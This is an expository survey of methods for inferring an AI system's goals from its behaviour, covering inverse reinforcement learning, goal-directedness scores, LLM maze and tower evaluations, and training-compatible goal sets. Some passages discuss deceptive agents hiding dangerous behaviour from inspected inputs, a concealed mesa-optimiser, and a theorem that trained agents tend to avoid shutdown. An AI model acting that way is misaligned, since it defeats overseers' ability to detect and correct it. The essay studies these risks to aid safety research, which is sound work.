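Research on inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour, has long shown why it is hard to rule out the contrived rewards and keep the real one. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

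Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition on rewards from the definition of an optimal policy. In every situation, what follows the chosen action must be worth at least as much, on average, as what would follow any other action. The worth of a situation is a weighted sum of the rewards that come after it, so each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, because it makes every action equally good. Doubling a reward that satisfies them, or adding two such rewards together, gives another reward that satisfies them.

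Among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, Ng and Russell picked the one under which that behaviour beats alternative behaviours by the widest margin. This may work well for training a robot to drive, but it is weak evidence about a system's objective, because the other rewards fit the behaviour just as well.

Behaviour that includes some randomness gives away more. An agent that takes one action twice as often as another reveals how much better the first one is by its own lights, if its choices follow the usual exponential rule. But a large ambiguity remains even then. Kang presents a theorem that goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a term of the form

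Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, γ is the weight on the future and Φ is any bounded function of the situation. Researchers call this change potential shaping. It moves reward from one time to another without altering which choices pay off overall.

For a model that writes text, the situation is the text so far, and we can weigh early and late rewards equally. Suppose one reward function gives 1 at the last word of a story that ends happily. A second gives 0.6 as soon as two characters make up after a quarrel, then adds 0.4 if the story ends happily or subtracts 0.6 if it doesn't. For stories with no such scene, it gives the same rewards as the first function. Every complete story earns the same total under both functions, so a model pursuing the first would have exactly the same output probabilities as one pursuing the second.

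Under porby's definition, model-level instrumental behaviour depends on whether a tilt serves a goal beyond the current prediction. A tester may find that a model writes too many reconciliations and too many happy endings, but can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the model favours reconciliations for their own sake or because they lead to happy endings.

### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume that the tester knows how the system turns its reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat errors in this assumption as a separate difficulty. An algorithm that infers rewards needs a model of how behaviour depends on them, and that model may be wrong. For instance, a model might assume that people always act in the way that best gets them what they want, when they often don't.

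*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) considers the case where the tester has to infer an agent's reward and its degree of rationality together. It describes an agent as a reward paired with a planner, which is whatever process converts the reward into a policy. Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy, because some planner ignores its reward and always outputs that policy.

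The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and that step takes very little code. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are about as simple as the policy:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that outputs the policy regardless
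- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does, with a planner that takes the worst immediate reward.

A sensible account of a person would also have to specify their biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this makes it longer than the absurd accounts. They also show that reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Choosing the simplest account therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and reliably blunders.

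The argument has two weaknesses. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could devise a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The claim that sensible accounts are long is also a conjecture, supported by examples such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. The proof that simplicity does not distinguish a reward from its negative needs much weaker assumptions.

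The argument also applies to predictors, where it gives a third explanation for why the model wrote happy endings 65% of the time when the true rate was 62%. The model may favour happy endings or have the frequency wrong, but it may also dislike them and be bad at avoiding them. Nobody would take this third explanation seriously, but the reason for dismissing it doesn't come from the model's outputs.

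A simple error can still reasonably make a tester more suspicious than a complicated one. This model's error can be described with a single number, because it amounts to multiplying the true odds of a happy ending by 1.14. Another model might have millions of small errors with no pattern, which would take a long list to describe. However, a simple misconception about endings can be described just as briefly as a simple preference for them.

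To go further, the tester needs assumptions about rewards or rationality that can't be learned from observation, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. They think people share many of these, which would explain why people often agree about what others want. For a trained model, knowledge of the training process may also make one reading more likely than another. Researchers can also examine the model's internal computations, which the argument doesn't cover because it concerns only behaviour, but they would still have to decide which internal states count as goals.

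### What behaviour can still reveal

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies what can be learned when the evidence fits more than one reward. Lazzati and Metelli work with the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the evidence. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error and reporting that error, which they call the uninformativeness of the evidence.

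In the three-outcome example, suppose the model's errors do come from a reward and β is between 0.5 and 1.5. The model's preference for B over A is β × (0.288 + 0.223), so it is between 0.26 and 0.77. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.51, and the uninformativeness is 0.26. The model prefers B for every β in this range, so only the size of the preference is uncertain.

A tester who knows β can also use the probabilities to recover how much more total reward one complete continuation of a prompt receives than another. This works if the shaping function is zero at the end of a text, because potential shaping then adds the same total to every complete text that begins from that prompt. The probabilities still don't determine how the reward is spread over the words, or how the rewards for continuations of different prompts compare.

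Economists remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, and the model specifies its cost. Kang proves that behaviour then determines the other rewards. Someone testing a language model could similarly set the reward for ending the text to zero in every situation. This would single out one reward function, but the choice of zero would be a convention, because nobody knows what reward, if any, the model assigns to ending a text.

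Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate the reward from the shaping automatically. Kang shows that it needs several conditions to succeed, including that the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action taken in it. This condition is restrictive for a robot, whose position doesn't record how it got there. In a text, the situation includes every earlier token, so a reward on situations can depend on any past action and the condition excludes almost nothing.

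Watching the same system in different environments is more promising. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even when the evidence doesn't determine it completely. For a chess model, this might mean changing the rules so that familiar moves have different results. If the model's tilt followed White's chances of winning under each set of rules, a preference for White would explain it better than a habit of favouring certain moves. The method relies on the system having the same goal in every environment, which is a large assumption for a model that can imitate anyone.

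### Shorter lists and ranked lists

An exhaustive search would therefore be infeasible, and its result would be uninformative even if someone could complete it. A useful search has to restrict or rank the candidates.

Restricting the reward functions tested makes it possible for an imperfect model to pass. If a chess test covers only rewards that depend on who wins, a model with the wrong probabilities for openings will pass as long as its games end in White wins, Black wins and draws as often as the real games do. A failure then gives the tester some information, because the model could have passed.

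Ranking the candidates also has a statistical benefit. The calculation above divided the 5% risk of error equally among all the candidates. If the tester instead gives half of that risk to one leading candidate and divides the other half among the remaining 999,999, the leading candidate needs about 102,000 texts from each source, down from 364,000. The others need about 378,000, slightly more than before. Adding more candidates to the list does not change the leading candidate's figure.

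Both strategies require evidence that some goals are more likely than others. That evidence must come from outside the outputs under test, for the same reason that the tester had to fix the list in advance. It could come from an understanding of what training rewards, for example.

### Inputs that nobody tried

Every test discussed so far uses a particular collection of texts. If a behaviour would leave an unmistakable sign, and 364,000 randomly chosen texts show none, the tester can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 8 texts per million. This limit applies only to texts from the same source. For kinds of input absent from the collection, the tests provide no limit without a further assumption about how the model generalises.

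The same limit holds in the theory of reward inference. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour does not determine a reward's potential shaping or its values in situations the system never reaches. For a tester, a prompt that nobody has supplied is such a situation. A model might predict faithfully on every text written before 2026 but favour White in every chess game dated later. If all the test games are older, the results fit a reward given only for White's wins in later games exactly as well as they fit having no goal.

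porby makes the same point about agents trained by reinforcement learning. A utility function fitted to an agent's behaviour on one set of inputs may be extremely misleading about its behaviour on another, and a deceptive agent would keep its dangerous behaviour away from the inputs that people examine.

porby also draws a hopeful conclusion from this. Suppose that developers train a new predictor on the outputs of a deceptive agent, using only inputs on which the agent behaves well. Those outputs contain no examples of the bad behaviour, so porby expects the predictor to be very unlikely to reproduce it. The post offers this as a conjecture and reports no experiment. It depends on how the new model generalises beyond its training data, and tests that use only the well-behaved inputs could not confirm it.

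## Fitting a utility function instead of listing candidates

A tester who has no list of likely goals can choose a family of utility functions and use an optimiser to find the one that best explains a system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues developed such a method in 2024. Its main output is a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better than chance the best-fitting utility function predicts the system's choices. The tester still has to restrict the family, because an unrestricted one contains a perfect fit for any behaviour.

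### Scoring a known utility function

The score requires a model of how a system would act if it pursued a given utility function. Such a system could be more or less competent, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that it could achieve. For each one, they take the most random way of choosing that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. For a single decision, this gives each option a probability proportional to

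exp(β × expected utility of the option).

The number β measures how reliably the system pursues the utility function. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes more and more likely. The score uses whichever β best predicts the real system:

score = max over β of the average of Σ [ln p(d) − ln(1/n)].

Here d is the option the system chose, p(d) is the model's probability for that option, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions.

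In the earlier example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability

exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)].

Setting β to ln 2 makes this 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8, which matches the mouse's behavior. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss would give −0.69, and the difference is the 0.19 nats given earlier. For the perfect mouse, the average log probability approaches zero as β increases, so the difference approaches 0.69 nats.

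Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would change the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the ranking of outcomes would stay the same. When β is fitted, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely the system's results are to be an accident, and very bad results can be as unlikely to happen by accident as very good ones. A tester can tell the two apart by checking whether the system's average utility is above or below that of random choice.

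Under this definition, the score is zero for anything the system can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather. Every way of choosing then earns the same average utility, and the most random one is uniform choice, so the model predicts the system's choices no better than chance. Similarly, a language model can score above zero on how a story ends only when it writes the text itself, not when it only assigns probabilities to an archived story.

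### Searching for an unknown utility function

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues represent it with a neural network and fit the network and β together:

1. Start with a network that gives some utility to each state of the environment, and with some value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find how a system pursuing those utilities would act.
3. Compare the real system's behaviour with that of this simulated pursuer.
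4. Raise β if the real system earns more utility than the simulated one, and lower β if it earns less.
5. Adjust the network to give more utility to states that the real system visits more often than the simulated one, and less to states that it visits less often.
6. Repeat until the predictions stop improving.

The fourth step is enough when the utility function is known. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.6. The simulated mouse has an average of 0 when β is zero, so β rises to ln 2, the only peak, where both mice average 0.6.

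When the utility function is a neural network, the score can have many peaks, and the optimiser may stop at a low one. The result is therefore only a lower bound on the true score. A high score proves that some utility function in the family predicts the system well, but a low score may only mean that the optimiser failed to find one that does. This is a serious weakness in a search for hidden objectives, because testers would most like to rely on negative results.

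### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the method in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one extra square towards the cliff. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The network representing the unknown utility function had one hidden layer of 256 units.

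The first experiment mixed random actions into good play. With 10% random actions, the fitted utility function scored 26.1 nats over a run. The score fell to 2.9 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%, as it should for a system that chooses almost at random.

The scores for the true reward were much lower, starting at 2.4 with 10% random actions. A system that always played optimally scored 37.8. The large drop is likely because random actions are chosen without regard to how much reward they lose. A pursuer with a high β rarely makes a mistake that loses a lot of reward, such as stepping off the cliff, so a few random steps near the edge are enough to make a high β fit badly. The fitted function could give the cliff a smaller penalty, which may be why its score dropped less.

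The second experiment used optimal play throughout but made the goal easier by extending it from one square to up to four squares along the top row and the back column.

| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls because many ways of acting do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing that goal. The fitted score stays high because the system always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

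The search can therefore detect that a system is pursuing a goal but misidentify that goal. In this case it would report a narrower goal than the real one, and a tester who relied on it might not expect the system to go to another part of the region when an obstacle blocked the nearest squares. The first row also illustrates the lower bound, because the fitted function scored less than the true reward. A perfect search would have matched the true reward's score if the network could represent that reward.

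### Goals about the distant future

A hidden goal might concern events long after the system acts, which would be hard to observe. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with this. Suppose that a system's decisions D can affect a distant outcome T only through some intermediate variables S. Then

score for T ≤ score for S,

where each score is the highest that any utility function of those variables can achieve. A system that pursues a goal about next week must therefore appear at least as goal-directed about whatever carries its effects through tomorrow. They call these intermediate aims pseudo-terminal goals, because they look just like things that the system wants for their own sake.

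The proof constructs a utility function for S that gives each intermediate state the average utility that follows from it. Suppose a mouse values only its health next week, and has a 90% chance of being healthy if it eats the cheese and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If health has a utility of 1, eating is worth 0.9 and not eating is worth 0.3. Every way of choosing has the same average utility under the new function as under the original, so the two functions lead to the same predictions about the mouse.

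This could shorten a search considerably, since a tester can look for effects on tomorrow without guessing which later outcome matters. If the highest possible score for tomorrow were zero, that would rule out all goals that act through tomorrow. But the neural network search gives only a lower bound on that score, so a low result makes such goals less likely without ruling them out. A tester also can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the system has a goal concerning next week.

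The theorem also requires all of the system's influence to pass through S. A story's ending can depend on any earlier word, so the text so far is the only intermediate variable certain to carry all of that influence. That text includes the model's own output, and a score for a model's own output is uninformative.

### Applying the score to a predictor

The trivial utility function rewards exactly the text that a system writes. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score with this function, so MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little.

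Coarser variables, such as whether a story ends happily, avoid this problem. But the score depends on which variables the tester picks. If the model's objective depends on something the tester left out, the score may be misleadingly low. The number of categories also matters, since a yes-or-no variable can hide distinctions that a finer one would reveal.

Comparing a predictor with chance also counts the purposes in its data as its own, as in the chess example, and this can add a lot to its score. Suppose a story's ending is a single choice between happy and unhappy. In the earlier example, a perfect predictor writes happy endings 62% of the time and scores 0.029 nats for pursuing them, while the model that writes them 65% of the time scores 0.046 nats.

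A tester could use the true frequencies as the baseline instead of a coin toss. The perfect predictor would then score zero and the other model 0.002 nats. However, the tester would need to know the true frequencies, and still couldn't tell a preference from an error.

Some practical limits depend on the kind of system. The method needs more than a record of past behaviour, because the tester has to find out what would happen if the system acted differently. This is easy in CliffWorld. For a recommendation system that may be trying to change its users' tastes, the tester would have to try other recommendations on people or on a realistic simulation of them. A language model writing on its own needs no such experiments, but working backwards through every possible continuation is infeasible, so the tester would have to approximate that step.

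The score also holds only for the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an observer can rule out a decision in a new situation only if some alternative has higher expected utility under every model of the world that is consistent with what the observer knows. If the system ignores small differences in utility, the alternative must also be better by a clear margin.

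### Penalising complicated utility functions

MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial fits by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. The alternative is to allow any utility function but count complicated ones as less likely. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this idea to decide whether a system is better described as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which follows rules for responding to its inputs.

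In their general theory, a description that takes L bits to write has a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. For example, describing a network trained to choose moves in Go as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a very short description of it as an agent. Bayes' rule then combines these weights with how well each description predicts the behaviour.

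Orseau and colleagues tested the comparison on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. In the device descriptions, it responds only to its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The table gives the negative log probability of each path under the two kinds of description, so a lower number means a better fit.

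| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These verdicts match what most people would say. The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and the random path favours a device only slightly. The result for the path that changes direction depends on assuming that an agent may switch goals partway. Without that assumption, the agent's figure was 92.1 and the device would have won. The assumption matters for language models because their apparent goals change with the prompt.

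*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the experiments were small. They also gave the four balloons equal weight, so they did not test the penalty on complexity. That penalty has a theoretical problem. A program can combine a general-purpose planner with a utility function, so any agent can also be described as a device. The device description is longer only by the length of the planner, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit.

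Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which counts heavily against the built-in planner. But an agent description isn't penalized for its planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalizing utility functions more heavily, for instance by counting their length twice. The verdict then depends partly on how large an extra penalty the observer chooses.

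Under a different definition, a system is goal-directed to degree g if, for some utility function, every program that does at least as well as the system has a complexity at least g greater than that of the function and the beliefs the system needs, combined. Winning at chess is simple to define, but doing it well within a reasonable time takes a complicated program, so a strong chess player could have a high g. A creature that only twitches has a g of about zero, because a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches is as complicated as a program that produces them.

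Programs here have to be penalized for computing time as well as length. Otherwise, a short program that searched every possible game would play as well as the best player, and no chess player could have a high g.

This definition also excludes one of Mindermann and Armstrong's absurd explanations, in which a system's goal is the opposite of what it achieves and it reliably blunders. For example, it rules out the idea that a strong chess player is trying to lose, because the player is very bad at losing and a trivial program could do better. The definition excludes such explanations by assuming that a goal-directed system is good at pursuing its goal, which is the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong say is necessary.

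In practice, nobody can check every rival program, so this definition can't be used as a test. It also wouldn't distinguish a grandmaster from a model that accurately predicts grandmasters' moves.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers who study language models have mostly asked a simpler question, which is how hard a model works towards a goal that someone has given it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability with the formula

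(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose random choices build a 15 cm tower and a model's abilities would allow an 18 cm one. If the model builds a 17.4 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.8, because it gains 2.4 cm of the possible 3 cm over random choices. To estimate the height a model's abilities would allow, Everitt and colleagues tested the model on parts of the task separately and combined the results in 10,000 simulations.

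The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

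Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly on tasks that required measuring. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation, so longer contexts did not fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

The shortfall was small for the best models. *GDM paper*, a commentary on the results, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. We could therefore learn little from it about the much stronger models available now.

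Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of goals stated in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measurement. A low score could therefore indicate another objective, but the test doesn't identify it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. 97.3% of its moves were optimal on grids 7 squares wide, and 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

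The model was less reliable when the maze contained an object that looked like a goal. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

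Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An experiment like this can reveal a bias because the researchers know the optimal moves. But it doesn't show whether the model has a slight preference for keys or is predicting what players in games usually do, based on the text it learned from.

They then trained small neural networks to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. These networks identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. If the model represented the maze inaccurately, some of its mistakes might be sensible moves in the maze it represented. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one.

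This is weaker evidence than it appears. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, and the real maze explained the model's moves better overall (about 87%, compared with 82.5% for the reconstruction). The reconstruction did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also lets more moves count as optimal.

The activations also contained some information about upcoming moves. Before the model reasoned about the maze in writing, a decoder could identify its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%, while the reconstructed map became less accurate.

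To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, had no effect. The model may therefore hold the map without acting on it in that form.

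MacDermott and colleagues hope to fit utility functions to a network's hidden states, which would combine the two approaches. The tester would still have to choose which internal variables to include. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that such choices can't be avoided, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal workings.

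## What training rules out and what it leaves open

Although porby knows of no hard limit on which utility functions a model could learn, training imposes weaker constraints. A model that predicts its training data well can't shift its outputs on that data very far towards any goal, and this rules out many candidates. Where the data don't distinguish between two goals, which one the model acquires depends on how the network learns, and researchers disagree about what that process favours.

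### A limit from excess loss

One constraint covers every reward function at once. If a model's excess loss is K nats per text, it can shift the average of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most

√(K/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality. It gives half the limit that Braverman and colleagues use for rewards between −1 and 1, because the reward here has half the range.

The proof is short. Take a reward that is either 0 or 1, and suppose it averages a on real text and b on the model's text. Sorting all texts into two groups, those with a reward of 1 and those with a reward of 0, discards information, so it can't increase the KL divergence. Therefore

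K ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

The right-hand side and 2(a − b)² are both zero when b equals a. As b moves away from a, the right-hand side changes at a rate of (b − a)/[b(1 − b)], and 2(a − b)² at a rate of 4(b − a). Since b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, the right-hand side grows at least as fast. So K is at least 2(a − b)², and rearranging gives the limit. The limit also holds for rewards between 0 and 1, because a yes-or-no reward always achieves the largest gap (the total variation distance).

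For texts of 200 tokens, the limit works out as follows:

| Excess loss per token (nats) | Excess loss per text (nats) | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.00 |

If real stories end happily 62% of the time, a model in the first row must write happy endings between 52% and 72% of the time. The limit in the last row is 1, so a model there could write happy endings at any rate.

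K is an average over texts, so even in the first row the model could have a large tilt in rare cases. If K is 0.02 and the model predicts perfectly after 999 of every 1,000 openings, its excess loss after the remaining one could be 20 nats, and the inequality would allow any behaviour there.

### Why the excess is hard to know

A tester can easily measure a model's total loss on ordinary text, but calculating the excess requires subtracting the entropy of the text, which nobody knows precisely enough. In porby's soft-prompt experiment, the small model TinyLlama had a loss of about 2.3 nats per token. To show that such a model's excess was only 0.0001 nats, a tester would have to know the entropy to about one part in 23,000.

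A better predictor of the same text gives a lower bound on a model's excess loss, but no upper bound. porby's soft prompt lowered TinyLlama's loss by 0.04 nats per token, so TinyLlama's excess loss was at least that large. Over 200 tokens this comes to 8 nats, four times the level at which the limit no longer rules anything out.

The limit is more useful when the tester knows the true distribution. For example, someone who trains a small model on the output of a simple random program can calculate the program's entropy exactly. The same inequality applies to fine-tuning, where a developer can measure the KL divergence between the new model and the base model. Common methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback already penalise this divergence. If the divergence is 0.02 nats per response, fine-tuning has changed the average of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most 0.10. As in the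 earlier comparisons of this kind, the base model may already have had a tilt.

Like a test result, the limit applies only to the kind of text that the tester used to measure the excess.

### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the goals that training leaves open in reinforcement learning. They treat a goal as a reward function that assigns a number to each situation. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was the best available in each situation it visited during training.

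One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's experience fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still played competently but pursued a goal its designers had not intended.

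Krakovna and Kramar use the set to prove a theorem about shutdown. The agent is in a new situation where one action shuts it down permanently and the others keep it running. If shutting down is best under the agent's goal, the shutdown reward must be larger than the reward of any situation the agent could keep returning to, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these repeatable situations gives a new goal. This goal also belongs to the set, because the agent visited neither shutdown nor that situation during training. With the new goal, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.

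If there are n repeatable situations, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that avoid it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar call this retargeting. The term and part of the proof come from earlier work by Turner and Tadepalli.

Suppose the agent can either shut down and receive a reward once, or stay in one of three rooms forever and receive that room's reward at every step. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 10 can be assigned to these four options in 24 ways. If each step counts for 0.75 as much as the one before, staying in a room is worth four times its reward. In six of the assignments, shutdown has the reward of 10 and the best room is worth only 8, so the agent shuts down. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the total, a room has the 10 and staying there is worth 40, so the agent avoids shutdown. If each step counts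 for 0.9 as much as the one before, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward, and the agent avoids shutdown in all 24.

The proof swaps rewards in situations the agent did not visit. This leaves the set of goals that fit the agent's behaviour unchanged if the agent could not have reached those situations during training. If it could have, a large reward in one of them might have made a different action better, in which case the new goal would not fit that behaviour.

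The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to a model that writes text. If the situation is the whole text so far, it never recurs, because every token makes it longer, so n is zero. For a predictor, the useful part of the paper is the definition of the set.

### Objections to the even draw

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. The most important are that the agent learns a goal and that it is equally likely to learn any goal in the training-compatible set. They also assume that the agent cannot reach any training situation from the new one, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to the future.

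Alex Turner, co-author of the earlier work on retargeting, agreed that the conclusion follows from these assumptions but argued that it is unrealistic to assume goals are drawn evenly from all those compatible with training. Turner's counterexample is a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right during training. The compatible goals include ones that reward the bottom-left square in any new maze, and countless others unrelated to cheese. A goal drawn evenly from this set would rarely send the mouse to the top right, but the trained network's mouse tended to go there, and it pursued the cheese more strongly once it was close. Turner had predicted this by considering which behaviour training had reinforced.

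Krakovna replied that the theorem predicts only that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, whichever compatible goal it has, and isn't meant to predict where the mouse will go. She added that a tendency to head for the top right is also a compatible goal in a broader sense, and that systems with such tendencies would probably seek some power too. Turner answered that an argument becomes less convincing when its main assumption assigns a low probability to what real networks do. Turner still thought there was a reasonably large chance of power-seeking, but not because of this theorem.

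They also disagreed about the word "goal". Turner argued that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that adjusts the network, and that calling compatible reward functions "goals" suggests that the network contains one and maximises it. Another participant replied that behaviour can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network represents that function. This defence makes the theorem easier to apply, but it also means we learn less from knowing that a reward function is in the compatible set. Like the trivial utility functions, such a reward function may fit an agent's behaviour without helping to predict what the agent will do next.

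Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* includes Krakovna and Kramar's result in a wider examination of how far such theorems bear on existential risk from AI.

### A loss on every token

porby uses the idea of a training-compatible goal set to argue that predictors are less likely than other systems to learn an unwanted goal. According to *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, the important difference is how often training evaluates the model. A language model gets a loss for every token, as soon as it has made the prediction. An agent with a sparse reward may have to take hundreds of actions before it learns whether they were any good. Many different strategies may also earn the same reward.

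A pass-or-fail reward for a text of 500 tokens carries at most 0.69 nats of information, while the real tokens of the same text carry about 1,150 nats at TinyLlama's loss of 2.3 nats per token. Much of that is noise, since no predictor could have known which words a particular author would choose. But over trillions of tokens, feedback from the tokens constrains the model's output far more than pass-or-fail rewards would. porby adds that the frequent feedback guides the model during training, which makes a strange solution less likely.

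This is a strong argument about outputs, and the excess-loss limit is one way to quantify it. It is a weaker argument about goals, because a goal survives training if pursuing it would have produced the same outputs. That could happen if the goal concerns only inputs that never appeared in training, such as chess games from a later year, or if accurate prediction serves the goal, as it would for a system that predicted well so that people would deploy it.

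porby accepts that such a system is possible. In the scenario that porby finds most plausible, the network develops a mesa-optimiser, an internal process that searches for outputs serving some goal of its own. It performs well on some of the predictions, so training keeps it. It then spreads to others and behaves differently only on inputs outside the training data. For this to happen, the process would have to:

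- outperform every alternative that fits the training data more directly
- have enough room inside the network to plan beyond a single prediction
- acquire its unwanted goal early, while already being capable enough to hide it
- be simple enough for training to find by accident.

porby considers this path "hard and unnatural", though perhaps not impossible. Where the training data give no guidance, porby expects a predictor to produce badly calibrated nonsense, not competent pursuit of a goal. Nobody had tested this when porby wrote the post, and porby asked readers to run experiments.

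### Whether a loss is a utility function

The reader who objected to calling a loss a reward or utility function also questioned whether prediction requires frequent feedback. Generative flow networks, which also learn a probability distribution, usually compute their loss on complete sequences. porby agreed that there is nothing unique about token-by-token training, and worried that some other ways of training predictors might favour instrumental behaviour if developers pushed them far enough. The argument from frequent feedback therefore applies to the usual way of training language models, not to every predictor.

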